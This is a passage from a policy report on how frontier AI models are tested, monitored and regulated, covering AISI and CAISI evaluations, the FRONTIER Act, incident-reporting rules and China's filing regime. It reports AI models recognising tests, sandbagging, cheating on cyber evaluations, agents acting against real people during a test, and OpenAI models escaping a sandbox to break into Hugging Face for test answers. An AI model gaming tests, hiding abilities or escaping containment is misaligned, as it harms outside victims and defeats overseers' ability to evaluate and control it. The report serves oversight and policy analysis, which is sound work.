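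The test is good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from the inside, but it is weaker evidence about other networks. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an intruder who had already broken in would. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks, and nobody was monitoring it and responding to attacks, so the test doesn't show whether the models could get past a security team.

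OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-deployment version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the company had launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who want broader cyber help. AISI published its findings on 1 December, two weeks after the launch.

### What a clean result is worth

If Heron 2 fails all 12 of its attempts on a similar network, the result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 22 percent. If the true rate is 10 percent, the testers have a 28 percent chance of seeing no success at all, while a criminal who makes 20 attempts has an 88 percent chance of at least one. The testers would need about 300 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 1 percent with the usual 95 percent confidence, and that many attempts would be affordable at a few hundred dollars each.

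Repeating a test more times does not help if testers stop the model too early or otherwise fail to draw out its full ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports an earlier test on a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens. The model was still improving with larger budgets up to that limit, and an attacker with more money could exceed it.

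A model can also change after it is tested. Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in the April test, but a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts a month later (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The April result for Cooling Tower was therefore out of date by May. Completions of the first range also rose, from 3 to 6 out of 10 attempts, although a difference that small could be luck.

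A success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure shows only that these testers could not get it to succeed with their methods and budget. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". A failure deserves more weight if the testers removed the safeguards, trained the model on similar tasks, allowed large budgets and still saw it get stuck early. It deserves very little if they had only a week with the public version. In either case, the result covers only the abilities tested, so Heron 2's twelve failures at hacking do not show how much it knows about pathogens.

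### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In April 2026, AISI reported on an AI agent it had placed in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and worked out the identity of one of its human operators. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about the test or its scoring rather than just the task.

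A model's ability to recognise tests undermines some tests more than others. If Heron 2 recognises a hacking range but still performs as well as it can, the test measures its ability accurately. A test of whether it would attack a network without being asked is much less useful, because it may behave well only because it recognised the test. The model could also deliberately do badly on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Further training on the task makes sandbagging harder, and AISI has tried ten methods for detecting it, but a tester with 15 working days can't use every method on every ability.

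Models also cheat on tests, and in July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can inflate a score if the model finds a shortcut that a real network would not have, so testers have to read what the model did as well as count its successes. A single attempt can run to tens of millions of tokens, so testers now need software to do much of that reading.

Testing can itself cause harm. During what AISI calls a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and later changed its security. Any law that requires developers to give outside testers models without safeguards should also require the testers to contain them. Otherwise, each new tester is another place from which a model can escape or be stolen.

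### Who has to admit outside testers

American developers' agreements with CAISI are voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The agreements cover tests before and after release, including in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies may take part. By the time these three companies signed, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models that the public may never hear of.

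AISI's access is voluntary too. It has partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It can test open-weight models without an agreement, but only after release, when anyone can download them. It found in July that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders warned by a test of a closed model may therefore have only a few months before anyone can download a model with similar cyber abilities.

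The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, on top of their own tests. There are two exceptions. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, as described above. It may also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone suitable. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

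Heron's developer plans to launch on 1 March. If it opened a 20-day call for evaluators at the start of January, the call would close at the end of that month. If the evaluators then took 20 working days, their results would arrive just before the launch, with no time to fix anything. The developer therefore has to begin its search in autumn. The second exception could also become common, because few organisations have the staff and security for this work, and the company itself judges who is suitable.

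The American state laws require less. Large developers must disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but a California developer can comply without involving any. Only Illinois requires an outside party, a yearly auditor who checks compliance rather than testing the model.

### CAISI's capacity

CAISI has a budget of about $15 million. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) of the think tank Third Way considers this too small for reliable and systematic testing and wants at least $100 million a year.

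If five developers each release four major models a year, and testing each model takes six people six weeks, CAISI would need about 16 full-time testers. At $300,000 per person, they would cost roughly $4.8 million a year. CAISI could afford that, but it would also need new tests, because models soon become too capable for the old ones. If a new test environment takes eight people five months to build, it costs about $1 million. Eight new ones a year, covering hacking, biology and other risks, would cost $8 million, leaving about $2 million for computing power, secure facilities and all of CAISI's other work. Eight may be too few, since the models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI used it.

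On these figures, CAISI could run a limited testing programme for the leading developers, as its 40 evaluations suggest. It could not repeat each test hundreds of times, train special versions of every model or easily handle three launches in the same fortnight.

Making the tests compulsory would not solve this by itself. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release, but Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a model and that the developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would often miss deadlines, and the requirement would then be little more than a waiting period. Khan also notes that CAISI would develop its methods together with the companies whose models it tests. Some cooperation is unavoidable because those companies know their models best, but it gives them influence over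 how hard the tests are.

### Independent verification organisations

The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would have private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) do much of the checking. A new under secretary of commerce would license them. An applicant would have to submit a plan setting out its test methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new models. The under secretary could grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

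Only "very large" developers, roughly five companies according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, would have to hire an IVO. Both "large" and "very large" developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, compares the audit to checking that a student's essay answers the question, and the IVO's work to judging whether its arguments are sound. If Heron's developer had a framework that called only for tests in English, an auditor could confirm that the company followed it and find nothing wrong, but an IVO should ask why the framework leaves out Portuguese.

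| | Compliance auditor under the bill | IVO under the bill | CAISI now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company follow its own framework? | Do the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? | What can the model do that matters for national security? |
| Approval needed | None, but must show competence | Federal licence | None; it is a government body |
| Who chooses it | The developer | The developer, among licensed IVOs | The government |
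| Who pays | The developer | The developer | The federal budget |
| Timing | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months | By agreement with the developer |
| If it finds a grave danger | Reports departures from the framework | Must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours if the danger is imminent | Informs the developer and other agencies |

An IVO would report on the whole company, including its internal use of models, and send the report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. It would not certify a model as safe to release. Suppose that on 1 March an IVO reports that Heron 2's safeguards are inadequate. The developer has until 15 March to describe its corrections, and the IVO has another week to give an opinion on them. By 31 March the developer must send the under secretary its response with that opinion. The developer could launch Heron 2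 at any time that month unless the secretary issued an emergency order. Sexton's main objection is that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it.

The standard is also hard to apply. The bill counts risk reduction as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an IVO estimated Heron 2's benefits at $2 billion a year and considered one kind of disaster costing $1 trillion, the model would pass as long as the yearly chance of that disaster was below 0.2 percent. Today's tests can't distinguish 0.1 percent from 0.3 percent, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions.

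### Verifiers and their clients

To protect the compliance auditor's independence, the bill itself bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. It leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the under secretary. Even a strict rule on fees would not stop a developer from replacing a demanding IVO the following year. The market has five clients, so losing one could ruin a small firm.

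Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues that competing verifiers will keep improving their methods and that the government can revoke the licences of those whose work fails. King adds that no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but a developer may also avoid one known to be strict, so competition could raise or lower standards.

The rule on revocation is better designed. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report flaws in writing. But catastrophes are rare, so a lax IVO might work for years before anyone noticed, and an official might hesitate to close one of only two or three firms able to do the job. The bill also protects licensed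 IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Few firms could get insurance without that protection, but it leaves losing the licence as almost the only penalty for careless work.

A government tester has no clients to lose and can use classified information more easily than a private one. But it depends on developers for access while testing is voluntary, and the politicians overseeing it may put pressure on it. Sexton worries that the White House could interfere if the executive branch alone decides on releases, and that agencies work slowly. Khan suggests that with about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one that relies on a private assessment industry that hardly exists yet.

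Khan's argument seems stronger for tests of dangerous abilities, since paying for one good set of tests makes more sense than having several firms each build their own for a handful of customers. IVOs look more useful for continuously examining a company's security, management and internal use of models. Congress could make IVOs less dependent on their clients by having the under secretary assign them to developers and pay them from a fee on the industry. The under secretary would need enough staff to judge the IVOs' work, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the office in a single line of its definitions.

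## Monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal after release

Any judgement that a model is safe to release is provisional, because testers and the developer's staff examine it for a few weeks and millions of people may then use it for years. Updates and new uses make the tests out of date, and safeguards fail. Amazon researchers got around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, which led to a temporary export-control order in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

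Some failures are also too rare for tests to find. Suppose Heron's developer fixes the Portuguese flaw, opens the model to everyone in April and soon handles 100 million conversations a week. If another flaw appears once in 10 million conversations, testers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The public would run into it about ten times a week.

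### Monitoring a model in use

Product-safety law covers the period after release through post-market monitoring, the planned collection of information on how a product behaves in use. Article 72 of the AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The provider must write a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation, then actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. This duty starts at the same time as the other postponed rules for high-risk systems.

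The Lisbon bank that scores loan applicants with Heron would need such a plan. Its staff might recalculate the income of 50 applicants a week by hand. If the mistake about Portugal's fourteen salary payments affects one applicant in ten, they should find about five cases in the first week. Tracking defaults would miss the mistake, because applicants the bank wrongly rejected never get a loan to default on.

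Under the Code of Practice, signatories must likewise gather information after releasing a model with systemic risk to check whether their reasons for accepting the risk still hold, and must reassess the risk if they don't. The Code suggests methods such as bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, watching public forums for signs of misuse, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the released model. The American state laws have no comparable duty. Their closest requirement is that large developers describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

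Monitoring at this scale produces many false alarms. If 100 of Heron's weekly conversations are serious attempts to break into a network, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but also flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, staff receive 95 real cases among about 100,000 false ones. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take more than 80 full-time employees. The developer will probably have another model sort the flags first, which will also make mistakes.

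### What counts as an incident

When monitoring or a victim's complaint reveals a serious problem, the developer may have to report it to the authorities. The legal research group LawAI argues that mandatory reporting helps governments learn of serious events that companies might otherwise keep to themselves. Reporting rules differ mainly in whether they apply before anyone has been hurt.

| Rule | What counts | Who is told | How fast |
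|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Code of Practice, for models with systemic risk | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest |
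| California, S.B. 53 | Theft of or tampering with weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | "Critical safety incidents", as the state defines them | The supervising office | 72 hours |
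| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | As in California, but theft, tampering and loss of control count without any injury | The under secretary of commerce | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if death or serious injury is imminent |

The California deadlines come from the text of the statute in Counsel Stack, a legal database. An Illinois act that takes effect in January 2027 will also require developers to report critical safety incidents.

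Reporting deadlines run from different events. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, while the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The Code's deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. Article 73 requires a report as soon as the provider finds a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, with an outer limit of 15 days.

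The first report under the Code must describe the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The under secretary could require more by regulation. Until then, a company could comply with a few sentences that give officials almost no information about the cause.

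### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype could hack with some safeguards off. According to OpenAI (2026), the models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI identified its models as the source on 21 July (Tech Policy Press, 2026).

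OpenAI said its own security team had noticed the activity, but its announcement did not include the date of discovery. The table therefore shows the deadlines for two possible dates, the day the intrusion ended and the day OpenAI announced it.

| Rule | Did OpenAI have to report? | Deadline if it knew on 13 July | Deadline if it learned on 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No: the models under test were not a high-risk system | None | None |
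| Code of Practice | Very probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 18 July | 26 July |
| California | No, according to state officials | 28 July, had it qualified | 5 August, had it qualified |
| New York | No: the law was not yet in force | 16 July, had it applied | 24 July, had it applied |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, if escaping from a test counts as loss of control | 16 July | 24 July |

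The Code, which OpenAI signed in 2025, lists cyberattacks among the breaches that signatories must report within five days. OpenAI could argue that the Code is about models on the European market and that the prototype was never meant for release, but this argument is weak for GPT-5.6 Sol. Incident reports go to the AI Office, not the public, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI sent one.

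California's definition has four parts, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The damage was also far below the $1 billion in the state's definition of a catastrophic risk. The fourth part covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

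Only the fourth part is open to much dispute. The models certainly subverted OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not escape. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception, and the models seem to have been pursuing only a good score. LawAI calls it "far from clear" whether the breach was reportable under the California, New York or Illinois definitions. But a state emergency services official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

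The Illinois governor had signed that state's act three days before the intrusion began, so it did not apply either. The New York legislature's first text, from 2025, would have covered the incident more clearly than California's law does. It counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as an incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured.

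The FRONTIER Act's sponsors dropped the injury condition for loss of control, but the July text does not define "loss of control". A model that has left its sandbox and is breaking into another company's systems surely qualifies, but it is less clear whether a model that reaches one forbidden website for ten seconds does.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, may not require a report of the Hugging Face intrusion, even though its sponsors cited that intrusion as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill requires reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Because the intrusion began in a structured test, OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies, and the government could answer that the test ended when the models left the sandbox. The same article says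 the draft dates from 13 July, before the incident became public, which probably explains the wording.

The intrusion did not meet California's high threshold for mandatory reporting, and neither did similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A law meant to collect evidence about AI risks therefore missed some of the most informative events of its first year. The public learned about the intrusion without a mandatory report, but Hugging Face had already announced it, and OpenAI might have been slower to disclose a break-in that its victim had missed. Singer and colleagues say California still has work to do, including getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

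If the reporting threshold were very low, an agency would receive a report whenever a model looked for a shortcut in a test, which happens often, and would soon stop reading them. Developers would also have a reason to train away the behaviour that triggers reports, and a model trained this way might learn to escape only when nobody is watching. A reasonable rule would require developers to report any unauthorised access by a model to systems outside their control, whether or not it causes harm. This would cover the Hugging Face incident and exclude most cheating inside a sandbox.

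All these duties fall on the developer, although the victim may be the first to notice an incident. California has a channel for the public to report incidents, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. Hugging Face could have used it on 16 July, but could not have said whose model was responsible.

### Ordering a developer to stop

Incident reports are of limited use to an authority that can't act on them. In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops a product from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it back from existing ones or disables it. These are formally requests, but a provider that refuses can be fined as much as one that breaks the Act's rules on models.

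The AI Office would normally begin by demanding documents and perhaps evaluating the model. It may also hold a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer safeguards, which the Commission can then make binding. This process suits a dispute over a weak risk assessment, but it seems slow for a model that criminals are already using, and Article 93 sets no timetable for emergencies. The Article 93 power also covers only models on the EU market, so it would have been hard to apply to OpenAI's prototype.

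The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be quicker, and could also stop development and internal use. To issue one, the commerce secretary would need to find a present or impending risk of harm on the scale that the state laws define as catastrophic. The secretary could issue a provisional order earlier, based on a preliminary determination.

For example, the secretary could serve a provisional order on Heron 2's developer on 10 March. The order takes effect at once, and the secretary can skip advance notice if the danger is too urgent to allow it. The developer has until 20 March to request a hearing. If it requests one on the last day, the secretary must decide by 19 April and show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order expires on 24 April at the latest. A final order issued on 20 April would last until 19 July, and the secretary could renew it only on a new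 finding.

The bill lets courts review a provisional order only after a final one, except on constitutional grounds, so the developer could lose six weeks of sales before any judge considered the merits. The hearing offers some protection, though the secretary who issued the order also decides the hearing's outcome. However, a court case that suspended the order for six weeks would defeat the order's purpose.

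An order could apply only to certain users, purposes or channels rather than close the whole model. For instance, it could block Heron 2's cybersecurity functions for unvetted customers. A narrow order like this would spare the Lisbon bank from processing 500 loan applications a day by hand.

Under the Kill Switch Act, large developers would need the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. The homeland security secretary would decide when to intervene, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The triggers include ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage, or a model that tries to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown. These thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's.

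The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would conflict as written. The July text of the FRONTIER Act makes its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. The SAFE AI Act would give emergency powers to the commerce secretary, so Congress would have to choose which department should have them. Hashim and colleagues point out that the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately after passage, while most of its other measures would take 18 months. The details may change, because Trahan's office published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

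### Fines and enforcement

Suppose a developer with €20 billion in yearly turnover reports a serious incident ten days late. In the EU, the maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover, or €600 million, if the delay breaches the AI Act's duty to report without undue delay. The same maximum will apply to breaches of the duties for high-risk systems, including monitoring and incident reporting. In California, the maximum is $1 million, as it will be for a first violation in New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would count each day separately, so a ten-day delay could lead to a fine of $10 million.

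The American bills would set higher penalties for defying an order to stop. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability for wilful violations. The Kill Switch Act would allow fines of $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order and $2 million a day for having no kill switch, according to Roll Call. Even $20 million a day might not deter a company that expects to earn more by keeping its model running, which is a good reason to have criminal penalties as well.

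Neither California nor the AI Office had publicly announced a fine against a frontier developer by early December 2026. The AI Office had held the power to fine only since August. In California, enforcement had gone no further than the attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Since state officials think the intrusion was not reportable, any case would probably have to rest on something other than a failure to report it, such as a breach of OpenAI's own safety framework.

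### Models that nobody can withdraw

An order to stop a model works only if somebody controls it. When Heron runs on its developer's computers, the developer can obey an order within hours. If the developer has published the weights, it can only delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to delete theirs. Nobody keeps a register of who has downloaded a model, so the developer cannot notify them of a recall the way car makers notify registered owners.

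The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not cover a stranger running a downloaded copy of Heron. Extending the order to everyone would hardly make it easier to enforce, especially abroad.

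A flaw therefore does more damage in an open-weight model. Suppose a weakness in Heron leads to two serious attacks a month. If the developer hosts the model and takes two and a half months to find and fix the weakness, there will be five attacks. If the weights are public and attackers keep using them for three years, the total will be 72. The real difference may be smaller, because defenders adapt and attackers may switch to a better model, but the developer can do little to prevent attacks that use the public weights.

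Open models can also help defenders because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the intrusion with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work. The company then switched to an open model from China's Z.ai, Fortune reports. Hugging Face's security team could rely on that model because no other company could restrict it during an attack.

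Developers of open-weight models must rely on checks before release to catch problems that monitoring and recall could address in a hosted model. Testing the model without safeguards and after further training matters even more, because some users will run it that way. The safety margin should also be larger, because the developer cannot correct a mistake after release.

A developer could offer the model through its own servers for six months, watch how people misuse it and publish the weights only if nothing serious turns up. Researchers and small companies would lose half a year of free use. The delay would also achieve little if an equally capable open model were already available, so a rule requiring it should exempt models that add no significant danger beyond that of models anyone can already download.

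## Filing before launch in China and duties in South Korea

China checks AI services before the public can use them. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to people in mainland China has had to file it with the internet regulator and wait for a filing number. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to manage their risks but lets them launch without permission.

### From self-assessment to a filing number

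The procedure is based on the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued with six other departments. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Filing is compulsory for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", which roughly means the ability to influence what many people think or do. A general chatbot clearly qualifies. This requirement builds on the CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which already required filing and a security assessment from such services, as the law firm Han Kun explains in its 2026 overview of Chinese AI rules.

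Suppose Heron's developer were a Chinese company planning to open a Heron chatbot to the public on 1 March. It would go through these steps:

1. The company assesses its own training data, model and safeguards and writes a report.
2. It submits the report and supporting documents, such as its test questions and its list of blocked keywords, to the regulator's office in its province.
3. Officials there check the file and try out the chatbot with questions of their own.
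4. The file goes to the CAC in Beijing, which completes the filing and publishes the service's name and number.
5. The company launches the chatbot and displays the model's name and filing number where users can see them.

A travel company that builds an assistant on the filed chatbot through its API follows a lighter procedure. It registers with the local office, which issues a number without sending the case to Beijing, on the assumption that the underlying model has already passed the tests.

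### The tests in the national standard

Companies use a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, for the self-assessment. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with state bodies. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the full requirements.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as pornography and incitement to subversion, separatism or terrorism. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

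| What the company tests | Smallest test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample before collecting the data and another afterwards | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| All training data of one type, such as text, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| The same data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks in both checks |
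| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

Heron's developer first samples 1,000 posts from a web forum and finds prohibited content in 65 of them, or 6.5 percent, so it may not use the forum. It then checks the 15 trillion tokens it has kept. Its staff read 4,000 items and reject 120, a pass rate of 97 percent. Its software scans 1.5 trillion tokens and passes 98.6 percent, and both rates are high enough to pass the check.

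The company then tests the model's answers. The question bank must cover every language the service supports, so a company that offers Heron in Portuguese can't test it only in Chinese and English. But the standard sets no minimum for each language. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 sampled questions are in Portuguese, and Heron gives unsafe answers to 8 of them and to 62 of the other 960. It passes with a score of 93 percent, even though it fails one Portuguese question in five.

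The refusal tests are harder to pass because a change that improves the result on one can worsen the result on the other. Heron refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96 percent), but it also refuses 21 of the 300 it should answer (7 percent), which is too many. After the company loosens the filters, Heron wrongly refuses only 12 questions, but it correctly refuses only 284, one short of the 285 it needs. A third version passes with 287 correct refusals and 14 wrong ones.

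Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions, though that would be the easiest way to avoid unacceptable answers.

Because the samples are so small, a model that refuses 93 percent of forbidden questions in the long run has about a one in ten chance of passing the 95 percent test by luck, and a company testing itself can try again. The company also writes its own questions, and one of the standard's suggestions for safer training is to optimise the model on a bank of risky questions, so a high score may partly reflect training on similar questions. The officials' own questions are a better test if the company hasn't seen them.

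GB/T marks a recommended standard, and most of the sample sizes are in an appendix offered "for reference". But the standard is meant to support filing, so a company that ignored it would have to persuade officials by other means. CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts, because its AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

### Filed services, waiting times and refusals

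By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services and registrations for 955 applications built on filed models, according to the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. Companies therefore completed 497 new filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

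The pace of filings also rose during the year, from 48 in January and February to 133 in September and October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Registrations grew faster, from 46 to 224 between the same two periods. The rules have no compute threshold, so most of these services are far from the frontier.

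Foreign companies also file. In November, Apple completed a filing that extended its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in the business news outlet Yicai.

These totals show that the regulator approves many services, but its notices list only completed filings, not applications, refusals or waiting times. The available evidence on those comes from people who have been through the process. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company had failed at its first attempt without learning clearly why, and that the whole process took months. One company's experience two years ago is weak evidence of the average today, especially now that completions have nearly tripled within a year.

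### Whether the filing is a licence

The filing works as a licence for a public chatbot, because officials test the service before issuing a filing number and the company has to wait for that number before launching.

China calls the procedure a filing rather than a licence because, under its Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry can't create a licence through its own rules, and the Interim Measures are ministry-level rules. Under the same law, an agency normally has 20 working days to decide on a licence, which it can extend by 10, and must give reasons if it refuses. A company waiting for a filing number can't clearly rely on either the deadline or the right to reasons. If Heron's developer applied in early January under the licensing deadlines, it would have an answer before 1 March, but under the filing procedure it can't safely announce a launch date.

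Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants to move algorithm filing and safety assessment from ministry rules into higher-ranking law. He told Legal Daily (2026) that this would give them more authority and make them more effective. The change could also help companies if the new law set deadlines for decisions and gave companies a right to know the reasons for them.

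### What the filing controls

The system is built to control what a chatbot tells the public. The 31 risks do not explicitly include biological weapons, autonomous hacking or loss of human control. A request for help breaking into a hospital's network might count as "other content prohibited by laws", but the company does not have to find out whether Heron could carry out the attack itself. The 90 percent pass mark is also better suited to content than to severe risks. If one answer in ten is offensive, that is a nuisance the company can reduce over time, but a model that gave usable instructions for a pathogen that often would be extremely dangerous.

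Besides its content rules, the standard requires companies to regularly check their models for backdoors, audit the software they use, monitor for attacks and repeat their safety assessment after important updates.

Chinese policy addressed severe risks later, and largely through guidance. A national governance framework from September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, but companies don't have to pass a test based on it. Chinese experts are among those calling for more. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance.

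The focus on content also explains the gaps in coverage. The Measures exclude research and internal use, as Han Kun (2023) notes, so a company could use Heron 2 for its own research for six months without filing anything. They also exclude services offered only to people abroad.

The Measures only partly cover open-weight models, because they regulate services and publishing weights doesn't by itself seem to be a service. A Chinese developer could therefore put Heron's weights online without a filing number, but would need one for its own public chatbot. Another company that downloaded the weights, trained the model further and opened a chatbot in China would also need one, since it would no longer be using the filed model as is. This approach makes sense if the aim is to control what Chinese users read, but it offers weak protection against hackers or weapon makers, who can run the weights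 privately.

Services that run on a phone are an intermediate case, because the company gives every customer a copy of the model but keeps some control over it. The standard requires activation through an official channel, a keyword filter on the device, and updates when the phone is online. Three of the services filed in September and October run on phones.

### Toward a general AI law

China still has no single national law on AI, as Caixin (2026) reported after a government briefing on 3 November. Its ministries have rules for particular uses, and a revision to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a clause on AI.

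The government has promised a general law several times this year. In its legislative plan of 11 May, it called for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature published a more cautious plan the same day, asking the responsible bodies to research and draft legislation, with deliberation to follow when appropriate, Legal Daily reports. The state planning agency said on 31 July that it would speed up work on the AI Law, according to the technology news site IThome (2026), and repeated this in November. At the November briefing, it also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported.

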